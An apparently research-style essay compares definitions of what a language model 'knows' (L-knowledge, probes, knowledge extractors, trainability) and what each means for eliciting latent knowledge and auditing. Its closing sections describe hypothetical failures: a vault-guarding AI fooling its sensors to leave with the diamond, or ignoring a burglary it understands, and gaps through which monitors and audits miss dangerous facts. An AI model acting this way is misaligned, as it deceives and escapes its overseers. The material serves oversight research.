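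Demski points out that a program could still cheat by recognising one situation, giving a built-in answer there and abstaining everywhere else. Recognising one situation out of infinitely many may take a long program. But if researchers test the definition on a million recorded situations, the program can compute a 30-bit checksum of the trace and compare it with a stored value. The chance that any of the other traces has the same checksum is about one in a thousand. Apart from the code for computing the checksum, this adds 30 bits to the program, which is less than four characters of text. L-knowledge is therefore a less strict definition when the range of situations is narrower.

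The definition is too strict in another way. A program that is right 95% of the time doesn't count at all unless it can identify the cases it would get wrong. Much of what people and models know is imperfect in this way. Demski mentions a relaxed version that would accept a fixed rate of errors but doesn't develop it.

L-knowledge avoids logical omniscience. There are fewer than 2^L programs shorter than L bits, so a model can have L-knowledge of only a limited number of variables. With L at 10, the maximum is 1,023. Researchers who picture knowledge as a net of questions can show that a question falls within the limit L without finding the best program. They split the question into easier ones until they reach facts that the predictor already represents. If answering takes two programs, 6 and 10 bits long, and each runs for 8 steps, the lengths add up to 16 bits and the running times to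 16 steps, so the total is 16 + log 16, or 20.

### The encrypted book

The formula K + log T comes from the theory of search. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, an introduction to the field, describes a method called Levin search, which runs all programs at once and gives each K-bit program a fraction 2^−K of the time. The 6-bit program above gets 1/64 of the time, so it finishes its 8 steps after 64 × 8 = 512 = 2⁹ steps of the whole search. In general, K + log T is the logarithm of the time this search needs to reach a program's output, not counting the time to check whether the output is right.

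A computer that performs a billion billion steps a second could carry out 2⁸⁰ steps in two weeks. If L is 80, the program has to be shorter than 80 bits, which is ten characters of text, and hardly any useful translator would be that short.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give an idea of realistic lengths. They looked for short programs that get a language model to do a task well, given access to its weights. On a test of school mathematics, three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, not counting the code of standard software libraries, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. This suggests that L would have to be in the thousands, although getting a model to do mathematics is different from reading a fact off its trace.

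With L that large, the owner of the encrypted book would have L-knowledge of SuperSort, which is what Demski wanted to rule out. Suppose the key is 128 bits long. A short program can try every key and keep the one that produces readable text. If each attempt takes about a thousand steps, the program may need 2¹³⁸ steps. A computer that tested a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years. But the logarithm of the number of steps is only 138, which counts the same as 17 characters of code.

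The encrypted book example suggests that the exact formula matters a great deal, although the researchers who describe the net of questions think it matters little as long as it increases with both length and time.

An obvious repair is to set a fixed limit on T, like the time limit on algorithmic knowledge. This excludes the exhaustive search, but it still allows a program that already contains the key. That program is only 128 bits longer than one that contains only the decryption method, and it runs almost instantly. Perhaps nobody can write it, but Demski's definition requires only that it exist, so the work of finding it doesn't count. Demski recognises that a translation could be easy to run and still be too hard to find.

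### Programs that nobody can write

This problem is clearest for mathematical facts. Let X be the claim that the smaller prime factor of our 2,048-bit number ends in 3. Because the truth of X never changes, either the program that always outputs "true" or the one that always outputs "false" is right in every situation. So every model, even one that has never received the number, has L-knowledge of X for a very small L.

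Cryptographers met the same difficulty with hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a string of fixed length. A hash function is supposed to be collision-resistant, meaning that it is infeasible to find two messages with the same output. But Rogaway (2007) explains in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that such a pair must exist, because there are more messages than outputs, so some short, fast program prints one. When people call a hash function collision-resistant, they therefore mean that nobody knows such a program, not that none exists, and a claim about what people know doesn't look like a mathematical statement.

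The traditional answer is to define security for a family of hash functions so large that a short program can't store a collision for each one, and then pick a function at random. Rogaway finds this artificial for a function such as SHA-1, because the US standards agency published a single function and never said it was chosen at random. He prefers theorems that give an explicit method for turning any attack on a system into a collision, rather than theorems that prove an efficient collision-finder exists if someone can break the system. With such a method, anyone who knows how to break the system also knows how to find a collision.

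Both answers can be adapted to knowledge. Following the traditional one, we could ask whether a single program reads off the prime factors of every number the model might hold. A program that only prints a stored answer would then fail. But the result depends on which family of questions we choose, as it did when we tested Christiano's program on numbers other than 113327.

Following Rogaway, we could require that somebody has the program or an explicit way to obtain it. What a model knows would then depend partly on which programs people can write. That is odd if knowledge should be a fact about the model alone, but the requirement suits an overseer, who can't use a program that nobody knows how to obtain.

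### What the trace contributes

L-knowledge also doesn't require the program to use the model. A program that multiplies 26 by 37 can output 962 without reading the execution trace, so under this definition a model that only forecasts the weather has L-knowledge of the product.

In a similar case, some philosophers have argued that a waterfall could count as playing chess if someone interpreted its movements in the right way. They conclude that what a computation means always depends on an observer. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) replies that someone would need an efficient method for encoding a chess position in the waterfall and reading a good move out of it. Any such method would almost certainly solve the chess problem without the waterfall.

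So it would be better to ask how much the model reduces the work. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do this for whole tasks. Let C(T) be the length of the shortest program that reaches a certain score on task T, and C(T | θ) the length of the shortest program that does so with access to a model's weights θ. The information the model contains about the task is

I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ).

If the shortest program for a task is a million bits long without the model and 4,000 bits long with it, the model contains 996,000 bits of information about the task. With a similar subtraction, the weather model would not count as knowing the product.

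The subtraction still gives the wrong result in some cases. A very short program can print the last digit of the prime factor with or without a model, so the difference in length is close to zero even for a model that has found the factors. That model would be wrongly classed as not knowing the digit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also count only a program's length, so there is no limit on how long it can run.

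Measurement is difficult as well. They can't estimate C(T), which would require finding the shortest program that does the task without any pretrained model. For C(T | θ), they can find only upper bounds, because a shorter program may exist. An overseer who used L-knowledge would have the same problem. Finding a program can show that a model knows something, but failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't.

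### Facts that a plan relies on

An overseer may care most about the facts a model's plans rely on. Demski says that a model has planning-knowledge of X if its plans importantly rely on X, meaning that when X is different, the model acts differently but still achieves similar ends. This is close to Christiano's use-based definition. Demski conjectures that planning-knowledge of X implies L-knowledge of X for some fairly low L. If so, a reporter that revealed all of a model's L-knowledge would reveal any fact the model was using for a harmful plan.

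The conjecture is plausible for simple plans. Suppose the vault AI locks the east door if a thief is coming from the east and the west door if he is coming from the west. A very short program can look at which door the AI plans to lock and output which side the thief is coming from. If the plan also depends on which locks are broken, the program needs that information too, but it can look for it elsewhere in the trace.

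A computer's login system is a harder case. A well-designed one stores only a hash of the owner's password, then hashes whatever someone types and compares the two. If the owner had chosen a different password, the system would accept that one instead and still let the owner in. By Demski's informal definition, the system arguably has planning-knowledge of the password. Yet until someone types the password, the trace contains only its hash. A random password of 16 keyboard characters has about 2¹⁰⁵ possibilities, too many for anyone to search.

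The conjecture holds here because it uses the logarithm of the running time, so the search adds only a little over 105 to K + log T. The system has L-knowledge of the password for a fairly low L, but this doesn't help someone who has to find it. With a serious limit on running time, the conjecture would be false in this case. Demski could reply that the system relies on the hash and not on the password, or that checking a password isn't planning. Both replies are reasonable, but they need a more exact account of what it means for a plan to rely on a fact.

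Errors are another difficulty, because a model whose plan relies on an estimate of X that is right 95% of the time may lack L-knowledge of X in the strict sense. Even a proof that a suitable program always exists wouldn't give the overseer that program. A more useful result, in Rogaway's style, would be an explicit method that takes any model whose plans rely on X and outputs X.

### Knowledge extractors

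Cryptographers have explicit methods of this kind for certain secrets. They study protocols in which one machine proves to another that it knows a secret, such as a password or the solution to a puzzle, so they need to define "knows". *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) builds on an idea from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff that a machine knows a secret if an efficient algorithm, called a knowledge extractor, can output the secret by using the machine.

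One of their examples uses two networks of points and lines, G₁ and G₂, which are the same except for the labels on the points. The secret is the relabelling that turns G₁ into G₂. The machine first sends a randomly relabelled copy, H. The checker then picks G₁ or G₂ at random, and the machine has to show how to relabel that network to get H. A machine without the secret can make H from one of the two networks, which works if the checker picks the same one. This happens half the time.

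An extractor can get the secret by rewinding the machine to just after it sent H and asking both questions. The answers are the relabellings that turn G₁ into H and G₂ into H. Applying the first and then the reverse of the second turns G₁ into G₂.

Bellare and Goldreich's definition relates the extractor's work to the machine's success. If the machine passes the test with probability p, the extractor must find the secret in an expected number of steps of at most

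|x|^c / (p − κ).

Here |x| is the length of the problem, c is a constant, and κ is the knowledge error, which is roughly the chance of passing without the secret. The requirement applies only when p is greater than κ, which is 1/2 in the example. The limit is 2|x|^c steps for a machine that always passes and 100|x|^c for one that passes 51% of the time, because the second machine's success is much weaker evidence that it has the secret.

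This definition is better than L-knowledge in two ways. The same extractor has to work for every machine and every problem, so it can't have the answers built in. Its running time also counts in full rather than as a logarithm, so trying every 128-bit key no longer counts as a small computation.

The extractor's running time includes all of its own steps, but each use of the machine counts as a single step, however long the machine takes. A machine with unlimited computing power can therefore know things that the extractor could never work out alone. Bellare and Goldreich defend this against earlier researchers who thought it made no sense to talk about what such machines know. In practice, running the machine still takes time. *More on Proofs of Knowledge* (Halevi and Micali, 1998) proposes a stricter definition, which guarantees that the machine takes about as much time to prove its knowledge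 as it would take during an extraction.

Researchers could use an AI model in much the same way, since they can run it repeatedly from the same text and ask a different question each time. But an extractor has access only to the machine's messages, not its internal calculations. The definition also covers only knowledge that the machine demonstrates by passing a test, so it doesn't apply to a machine that holds a secret but fails every test. Bellare and Goldreich intended this limit because they were studying what a checker may conclude from a conversation.

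The definition also needs a test that a machine is unlikely to pass without the secret. Cryptographers can design one for a relabelling or a pair of prime factors, but nobody has a test for knowing whether the diamond is in the vault. *Proving Computational Ability* (1992), also by Bellare and Goldreich, extends the idea from knowing a string to being able to compute a function on a given range of problems, which is closer to what we want to know about a model that can multiply.

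### Readers with limited abilities

Encryption also motivates a definition of information. In the usual theory, an intercepted message carries as much information about an enemy's plans when it is encrypted as when it isn't, because unlimited computation could decode it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead choose a family V of prediction methods that an observer may use. The usable information that X gives about Y is

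I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | ∅) is the average error, in bits, of the best method in V without X, and H_V(Y | X) is its average error with X. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be inside or outside the vault. Without more information, the error is 1 bit. If the best permitted method can use the activations to give the right answer a probability of 0.9 each time, the error is about 0.15 bits, and the usable information is 0.85 bits. Decrypting a message can create usable information, although it adds none in the usual theory. The observer pays for computation within V, while any processing that someone did beforehand is free.

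Probes apply this idea to a model's activations. The restriction on the probe matters because, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues note, a transformer's activations preserve all the information in its input. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out the answer itself, which was the worry about the Othello board. A linear probe is much less able to do this, but it may miss a fact that the model represents in a complicated form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes such a representation as high in total information and low in usable information. Some newer tools for reading activations are themselves language models. Activation oracles, for example, answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. They can do some reasoning of their own, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that the other model had already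 reached it. They can also miss things, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies how further training can leave them unable to read particular concepts. Most of the work of using a probe comes at the start, when someone has to train it and usually label examples. After that, a small probe takes little compute to run.

### What people can check or train a model to provide

Christiano defines accessible information as the smallest set of information that is closed under two mechanisms, direct checking and transfer. A claim is accessible by direct checking if people can check it using other accessible information. It is accessible by transfer if the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides that claim. For example, people can check a forecast of what Alice will say tomorrow. If the simplest model that makes such forecasts would also be right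 about next year, then its forecasts for next year are accessible by transfer. Alice's thoughts probably aren't accessible, even if the model represents them in detail to predict her words, because putting them into language would take extra machinery that the simplest model doesn't need for forecasting. People have to do the checking, while the training process does the work of finding the model. Christiano leaves many details open, including how difficult a check may be, and he calls transfer "kind of dicey".

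Under a related definition, trainability, a model knows a fact if training it on labels that people can produce would lead it to state the fact. Labeling and training take work up front, but afterwards an answer may take only a forward pass. The definition is practical because developers can run the training and see what happens. But, as in the vault example, the training may produce a human simulator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, with each evaluator's quality included in the input, and then asking for an ideal evaluator's judgment. Nobody can supply examples of that judgment, so the method depends on the model generalizing correctly from the evaluators it was trained on.

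Training can also teach a model something it didn't know. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure to help distinguish this from bringing out an ability the model already had. The first time the model is given each training example, they record −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct label. They add up these numbers and subtract the total the fully trained model would get on the same number of new examples. The difference is the amount of general information the model has absorbed.

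Suppose a model learns to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5 until it has learned the task, and a probability of 1 after that, including on new questions. If learning the task takes 10 examples, the model has absorbed 10 bits. If it takes 600, the model has absorbed 600 bits, and the training is more likely to have taught it something. A few labels may be enough when a model can already follow several rules and training only has to indicate which one people want. By contrast, the luckiness scores in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment were arbitrary, so training had to supply them. Specifying 100 scores from 0 to 99 takes about 664 bits.

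Donoway and colleagues stress that the result depends on the training method, and their measure has no natural point at which bringing out an ability becomes teaching one. After the initial training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to raise its score on the school mathematics test to 58.4%. That is about as large as the model itself, and it is hard to say that a model already knew how to do something if it needed that much help. After the developer trained the model further, it scored higher than that, and making the program longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved its score. The further training included examples from the test's training set, so part of the improvement may have been new learning.

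## Which test cases each definition counts as knowledge

The definitions differ on all six test cases. In the table, "depends on" is followed by something the definition doesn't specify, such as how long a model may reason or how large a probe may be.

| Test case | Occurrent belief | Dispositional belief | Logical closure | Use-based definition | Ascription | L-knowledge | Restricted probe | Trainability |
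|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | depends on the prompt | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | depends on the prompt | yes |
| Short sum | no | no | yes | depends on the task | depends on reasoning budget | yes | no | yes |
| Vault question | no | no | yes | depends on what the forecast shows | yes | depends on L | depends on size of probe | depends on amount of training |
| Hard factorisation | no | no | yes | no | no | depends on L | no | no |
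| Unwritten rule | no | depends on theory of belief | no | depends on whether the rule helps | yes | no | no | depends on amount of training |
| Idle variable | depends on whether belief requires use | depends on whether the model can retrieve it | yes | no | depends on access to activations | depends on L | yes | depends on amount of training |

Bringing the queen out early is usually bad chess, so strictly speaking, nobody can know that the program should do it. A "yes" in that row means only that the program has the rule under that definition.

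### One more step in the vault

The predictor has coordinates for the diamond and the walls but no variable that records whether the diamond is inside the vault, so it has no occurrent or dispositional belief that the diamond is inside. If the vault is a box, the diamond is inside when each of its three coordinates lies between those of two opposite walls, which takes six comparisons to check. Ascribing the answer to the predictor is reasonable because the person ascribing it adds only those six comparisons, and it would be odd if so little work separated knowing from not knowing. But anyone who allows six comparisons has to decide how many more to allow.

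The use-based definition doesn't require the predictor to have a state that stands for "inside". If the camera has a clear view, a theft changes the forecast video, so the predictor's success depends on whether the diamond is inside, and the predictor knows the answer. If a screen blocks the view, the forecast is the same whether or not the diamond is inside, and the predictor doesn't know. The researcher who pictured knowledge as a net of questions would also like to say that the predictor knows the answer, but doubts that Christiano's limit on the reporter's complexity would then hold. The limit may cover only information that the predictor explicitly represents. Answering the vault question takes a further calculation, and other questions can take much longer ones.

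The short sum also needs further calculation, but some researchers would still count it as a belief. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) defines a belief as any proposition that a model considers true. It calls a belief explicit if the proposition appeared in the training data and implicit if the model reconstructs it by combining information. By this definition, a model that accepts "26 × 37 = 962" believes it, whereas Audi would say that the model is only disposed to believe it. The identity of City 50337 would be an implicit belief even if the weights store it, because no training document stated it.

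### When the probe does the work

A linear probe can separate cases only with a single flat boundary. If the diamond can be outside the vault on any side, no such boundary separates inside from outside, so a linear probe can't compute the answer from the coordinates. A slightly larger probe can, with six middle units that each check one wall and an output unit that activates only if all six checks succeed. This probe would answer perfectly even if the predictor had only the coordinates, so we can no longer infer from the probe's success that the predictor had computed whether the diamond was inside.

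Several methods are meant to show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gives words arbitrary labels, which only the probe itself can learn, and subtracts the probe's accuracy on these labels from its accuracy on the real task. The difference is called selectivity. For parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as larger ones and more selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects selectivity as a way to choose probes and prefers more complex ones, since a simple probe may lead researchers to misjudge what a model has learned.

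Selectivity wouldn't reveal that the six-unit probe does the comparison itself, because the probe is too small to memorise many arbitrary labels but can still compare coordinates. An argument in *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) has the same limit. It shows that a probe with little capacity can't fit a large set of labels unless the model already contains information about them. For example, a probe that can hold 1,000 bits could match at most about 56% of 100,000 random yes-or-no labels on average. If it scores 95% on real labels, the model must have supplied some of the information. In the vault case, though, we already knew that the model supplied the coordinates.

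The problem remains when researchers intervene on the activations. In one kind of test, they propose an algorithm and learn a map between its steps and a network's activations. They then use the map to transfer the value of one step from one input to another, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network to any algorithm.

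Sutter and colleagues also ran the intervention test on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a powerful enough map, the untrained models passed the test 100% of the time. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough. Success with a simple map is therefore evidence about the model, but Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how simple the map has to be.

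A comparison can help even without a cut-off. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a model's complete input constrains its activations, so a probe can reveal only how the model has organised the information in that input. The paper therefore calls for reconstruction baselines, which test how much a reader could rebuild without the activations in question. In the vault case, researchers could give the six-unit probe the coordinates alone. If it did just as well with those as with later activations, its success on the activations would be no evidence that the predictor had worked out the answer.

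### The hard factorisation

Under logical closure, a model that holds the 2,048-bit number knows its factors, which is a good reason not to use closure to define what models know. Under most of the other definitions, the model doesn't know them, because factoring the number takes more computation than anyone can carry out, and that limit changes. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which Weis found with Claude in September. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics chips, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of 30 such chips for a year.

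The usual rough formula for the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size, implies that 2,048 bits would take about 35 billion times as much work, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. More chips alone therefore won't change the verdict, but a better method might. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports progress on 1,024-bit keys but says that 2,048-bit keys remain secure. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. If someone published a fast way to factor, existing models could use it to find the primes without any change to their weights.

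Xu and colleagues note that there can be much more usable information in one direction than in the other. For a reader limited to efficient programs, two primes provide a lot of usable information about their product, but as far as cryptographers know, the product provides almost none about the primes.

L-knowledge has the same problem here as with the encrypted book, because it counts only the logarithm of the running time. A program that tries every odd divisor works for every number and contains no stored answers. It might need 2¹⁰²³ divisions, but its score would still be well under 2,000, and L has to be in the thousands for the definition to cover ordinary abilities. So any model that holds the number would have L-knowledge of its factors.

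The use-based definition needs a limit on computation to count the vault answer as knowledge and exclude the primes, although it seemed not to need one. Suppose a model encrypts messages with the 2,048-bit number. If the primes had been different, their product would have been different too, and the model would have had to behave differently to succeed. The definition therefore seems to count the primes as knowledge. One could exclude them on the grounds that they affect the model's behaviour only through their product. But whether the diamond is inside affects the predictor's forecast only through the coordinates, so the same reasoning would exclude the vault answer.

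The trainability definition most clearly excludes the factors of a new 2,048-bit number from what a model knows. People can produce as many labelled examples as they like by multiplying pairs of primes, but as far as anyone knows, no practical amount of training on them would teach a model to factor such a number.

### The unwritten rule

The ascription definition counts the chess program's case as knowledge because "it thinks it should get its queen out early" predicts the program's moves, and the person ascribing the belief hasn't done any hard work for the program. Smolin (2026) runs a test of this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The method infers a single number from a model's outputs, treats it as the model's degree of belief, and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The number was a useful guide for highly capable models. New prompts matter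 because a belief inferred from ten games and tested only on those games might merely redescribe them.

Predicting the moves correctly doesn't show what mechanism produces them. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that degrees of confidence derived from choices alone can't provide insight into a model's processing if they play no causal role in it. The same is true of the queen rule, since several quite different mechanisms could produce the moves it predicts.

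A model's reports and its choices can also support different ascriptions. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) have models choose between two options described by graded attributes, then compare the attribute a model reports as most important with the one its choices suggest mattered most. If the two differ, a "yes" in the ascription column could refer to either attribute.

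Probes are poorly suited to this case. Training a probe requires examples where the fact holds and examples where it doesn't, but the program has the same habit in every game. Someone could train a probe to detect that the queen is about to move, but that wouldn't reveal a rule. L-knowledge gives the wrong result for a different reason. A program that always outputs "false" is right about whether the queen should come out early, so the chess program has L-knowledge that it shouldn't, even though it brings its queen out early.

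### The idle variable

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes information that later computation never accesses, such as "leftover" information from earlier processing. A probe can read this information if the model represents it in a simple enough form, but under the use-based definition, the model doesn't know it. Someone ascribing beliefs to the model would have no reason to mention the information if they saw only the outputs, but would have a reason if they could study the activations.

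A related case occurs when models make mistakes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the last layer still identified the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The information didn't help the model answer on those trials, but it was what the task called for, whereas no output ever depends on the idle variable. It would be natural to say that the model knew the value and failed to use it, as we say of someone who calls a friend by the wrong name. The use-based definition can count this as knowledge if the information generally helps the model.

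### Three questions behind the disagreements

Most of the differences between the columns come from three questions.

Occurrent belief requires some current state of the model to represent the fact, and so does dispositional belief on the representationalist view. By these definitions, the model knows the capital of Canada but not a product it hasn't calculated, and the predictor doesn't know the vault answer until it makes the six comparisons. A probe can test for a state that represents the fact only if the probe is too weak to work out the answer itself.

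Whether the idle variable counts as knowledge depends on whether the definition requires the model to use the fact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* distinguishes the total information that someone could decode, which a probe measures, from the information that later computation does decode, which the use-based definition is about.

The definitions differ in who or what must do the remaining computation. Closure doesn't require anyone to do it, which is why even the prime factors count. Under ascription, the model must do the hard part. Under L-knowledge, a program that reads the model does the work, and a probe does as much as its size allows. With trainability, the training process does some of the work in advance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the term "reachability" for the performance that further training can attain with specified procedures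 and a specified budget. A claim that training could bring out a fact is not very informative unless it specifies the budget.

Someone who says that the predictor doesn't know the diamond is gone may mean that it hasn't made the comparisons, or that its forecast doesn't depend on the theft. Either can be true without the other, and more computation would fix only the first.

### What philosophers and computer scientists accept

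Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, restated five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models and surveyed 105 people, half of them philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with each definition from 1 to 5. Below, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

- Knowledge is true belief. In the formal version, the model must also believe everything that follows from the fact, and nothing that contradicts it. 49% of philosophers disagreed, while 52% of computer scientists agreed.
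- Knowledge is true belief with a justification. 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed.
- Knowledge is a basic state that other concepts can't define. For a model, this means that the fact is in its "knowledge bank". 84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists disagreed.
- Knowledge is true belief that comes from intellectual virtue, or aiming at the truth. 62% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed.
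- Knowledge is belief that leads to correct and relevant predictions. 60% of philosophers disagreed, and computer scientists were split, with 36% disagreeing and 31% agreeing.

Among the philosophers, 11% said that language models know things now, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. In each group, more people thought that language models could know things in theory: 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. The groups are small, and 11% of the philosophers is about six people.

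Fierro and colleagues also describe a stored fact that counts as knowledge under some definitions but not others. Llama 3 8B Instruct said that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. So it didn't know that platypuses are mammals under the true-belief definition. It did know this under the justification definition, because it could explain the classification correctly step by step, and under the prediction definition, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right most of the time.

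For brevity, the survey left out the requirement that someone who knows a fact must also believe what follows from it, although the first definition includes it and the last includes a looser form. The results are therefore weak evidence about what respondents would say of the short sum or the vault. Few of them would probably accept the strict version. Hintikka's closure rule adds consequences to what someone knows, but under this requirement, someone who doesn't believe a consequence doesn't know the original fact either. In standard logic, every mathematical truth follows from any claim, so a model that doesn't believe the correct factorisation of the 2,048-bit number would not know that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. The prediction definition avoids this by considering only relevant consequences and requiring them only with some probability.

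### One notion or several

Choosing one notion of knowledge keeps researchers from changing standards without noticing. Fierro and colleagues found that studies of editing facts in models often use a single correct answer to decide which facts a model knows, but count an edit as successful only if the model also answers rewordings correctly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues needed one definition for both what a model expresses and what it encodes internally. If they had used a looser definition for the internal measure, the 40% gap between the two might have come from the difference in definitions.

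*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) proposes a single candidate, tacit knowledge as Martin Davies defines it. His definition suits the narrow rules that Llama uses for arithmetic, because it concerns the structure that explains a system's performance. It is less suited to the vault question, whose answer depends on a calculation that no part of the predictor has done, and to the idle variable, which explains none of the model's behaviour.

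Using several notions of knowledge preserves differences that a single verdict would hide. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested language models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering their activations along the direction a probe had found reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Someone predicting whether a model will contradict itself needs the coherence result, which the verdict "the model has beliefs" leaves out.

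*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a qualified term such as "F-belief" can name a real mental property, even if that property lacks much of what human belief involves. This is a reply to the worry that qualified notions make knowledge too easy to attribute, since anyone can define a sense of "belief" that a model satisfies. Whether such a property is mental is a further dispute, but the properties in the table are real enough to investigate. For example, researchers can test whether a linear probe reads the diamond's location.

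It is better to keep several notions of knowledge but choose one for each study or safety claim before anyone sees the results. Researchers can mean different things by "know" in different studies, but they must state the parameter each time, as in "the model gives the product in one forward pass" or "a linear probe finds the diamond's coordinates in the last layer". Two people can agree on both statements and still disagree about whether the model knows that the diamond is in the vault.

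## What the choice of definition changes for oversight

Abram Demski describes two ways the AI that runs the SmartVault could fail its owners, which he calls malign use and malign negligence of latent knowledge. In malign use, the AI uses knowledge its owners lack to launch itself into space with the diamond undetected. Everything looks normal on the sensors until someone goes inside and finds the building empty. In malign negligence, a burglar takes the diamond by exploiting the sensors. The AI understands what is happening but does nothing, because the theft doesn't affect its reward.

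Christiano's use-based definition works well for cases where an AI uses what it knows to cause harm. The launch succeeds only because the AI's plan depends on what the sensors can't detect, and with different sensors it would have needed a different plan. A reporter that revealed every fact the AI's success depended on would therefore reveal the trick, and the owners could reject the plan.

Like the theft behind the screen, the burglary is harder for that definition to handle because nothing the AI does depends on it. The case is harder still if the AI has represented only a man beside a junction box and a camera that lost its signal a second later, and has never connected the two, because it then has no belief about a burglary to use. The owners would still complain that the AI should have noticed the burglary, but that complaint is about what it could have worked out.

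Demski suggests using L-knowledge to make "could have" precise. If the AI has L-knowledge of the burglary, a computationally close version of it would take the burglary into account. The owners want training to produce that version. If the AI lacks L-knowledge of the burglary, a version that took it into account would take too much computation to run or be too hard to find. Because L-knowledge gives little weight to running time, the owners would have to add a firm limit, such as a minute of computing for each alarm. The AI would then be at fault for not connecting the man with the camera, but not for failing to decrypt the burglar's messages.

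### Whether a broad definition is the safe choice

Demski argues that a definition can safely count too much as knowledge. If everything the model really knows is also L-knowledge, and a reporter can state any L-knowledge on request, then the reporter is at least as informative as an honest translator of the model's own beliefs. It will sometimes state a truth the model didn't know, but hearing it does the owners no harm.

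This is right about the content of the answers, but it leaves out the effort needed to get them. If L is 1,000, the definition allows for up to about 10³⁰¹ separate facts, so the reporter can't list them all. It can only answer questions, and owners won't ask whether the vault has left the ground if they have never imagined that it could.

A single answer can also take too long to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI can be far too long to write out in steps that people can judge. If the written version grew with the square of the original, a computation of a million steps would need an explanation of a trillion steps, which would take about 32,000 years to read at one step a second.

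A reporter that could derive everything would be more capable than the model it reports on, so the owners would have to find out what the reporter knew.

Suppose a regulator requires developers to disclose everything that follows from what a model holds. A spelling checker would fail if its files happened to include a 2,048-bit number, because nobody can state the number's prime factors. A model planning to steal the diamond would fail too. Since both fail, the regulator would in practice have to apply some easier, unstated standard to tell them apart. Christiano can leave borderline cases for later because he is looking for a method, but an auditor has to reach a verdict on the model at hand.

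Adding a token budget to a broad definition gives developers a standard they can meet or fail to meet, such as "whatever the model can work out about this plan with 100,000 tokens of reasoning." But the budget removes the guarantee that made the broad definition attractive, because the definition no longer covers a fact that takes 200,000 tokens to work out.

### Facts derived after an audit

An auditor could instead look only for facts that the model already represents. This is more manageable, but the result can go out of date without any change to the model's weights. An audit of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a month before it produced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, would probably have concluded, correctly, that the model didn't know the conjecture was false. That discovery harmed nobody, but a model could find a way around a security system in the same way.

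The number of runs matters as well as their length. Suppose a model works out a dangerous fact once in a million runs. An auditor who makes 1,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this. If users then make ten million runs, it will happen about ten times.

Users also supply premises that the auditor never had. A model may have stored one of the two notices about the bridge, and a user may upload a document containing the other a year later. An auditor examining only the weights could not find a conclusion that depends on both.

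A system may change how it reasons. *Towards formalizing universality* considers an agent that starts with strategies that worked in training, then uses reasoning to design new ones, which it may adopt with little or no testing. Christiano hopes that an overseer who knows everything the original process knows will also understand why that process expects the new one to work, and so be able to oversee the new one too. The overseer has to repeat this for each new process, because an overseer who stops after the original won't have the same understanding of its successor.

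Auditors can reduce the problem by giving a model more computation than any single user will. They can't match the combined computation of all its users, so someone has to keep monitoring the model after release. The narrow definition, which counts only represented knowledge, is more useful for this. Once a model has derived a dangerous fact and is using it, the fact is represented somewhere, so a monitor can look for it. But the monitor has to find it before the model acts, which may leave very little time.

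### What amplification can supply

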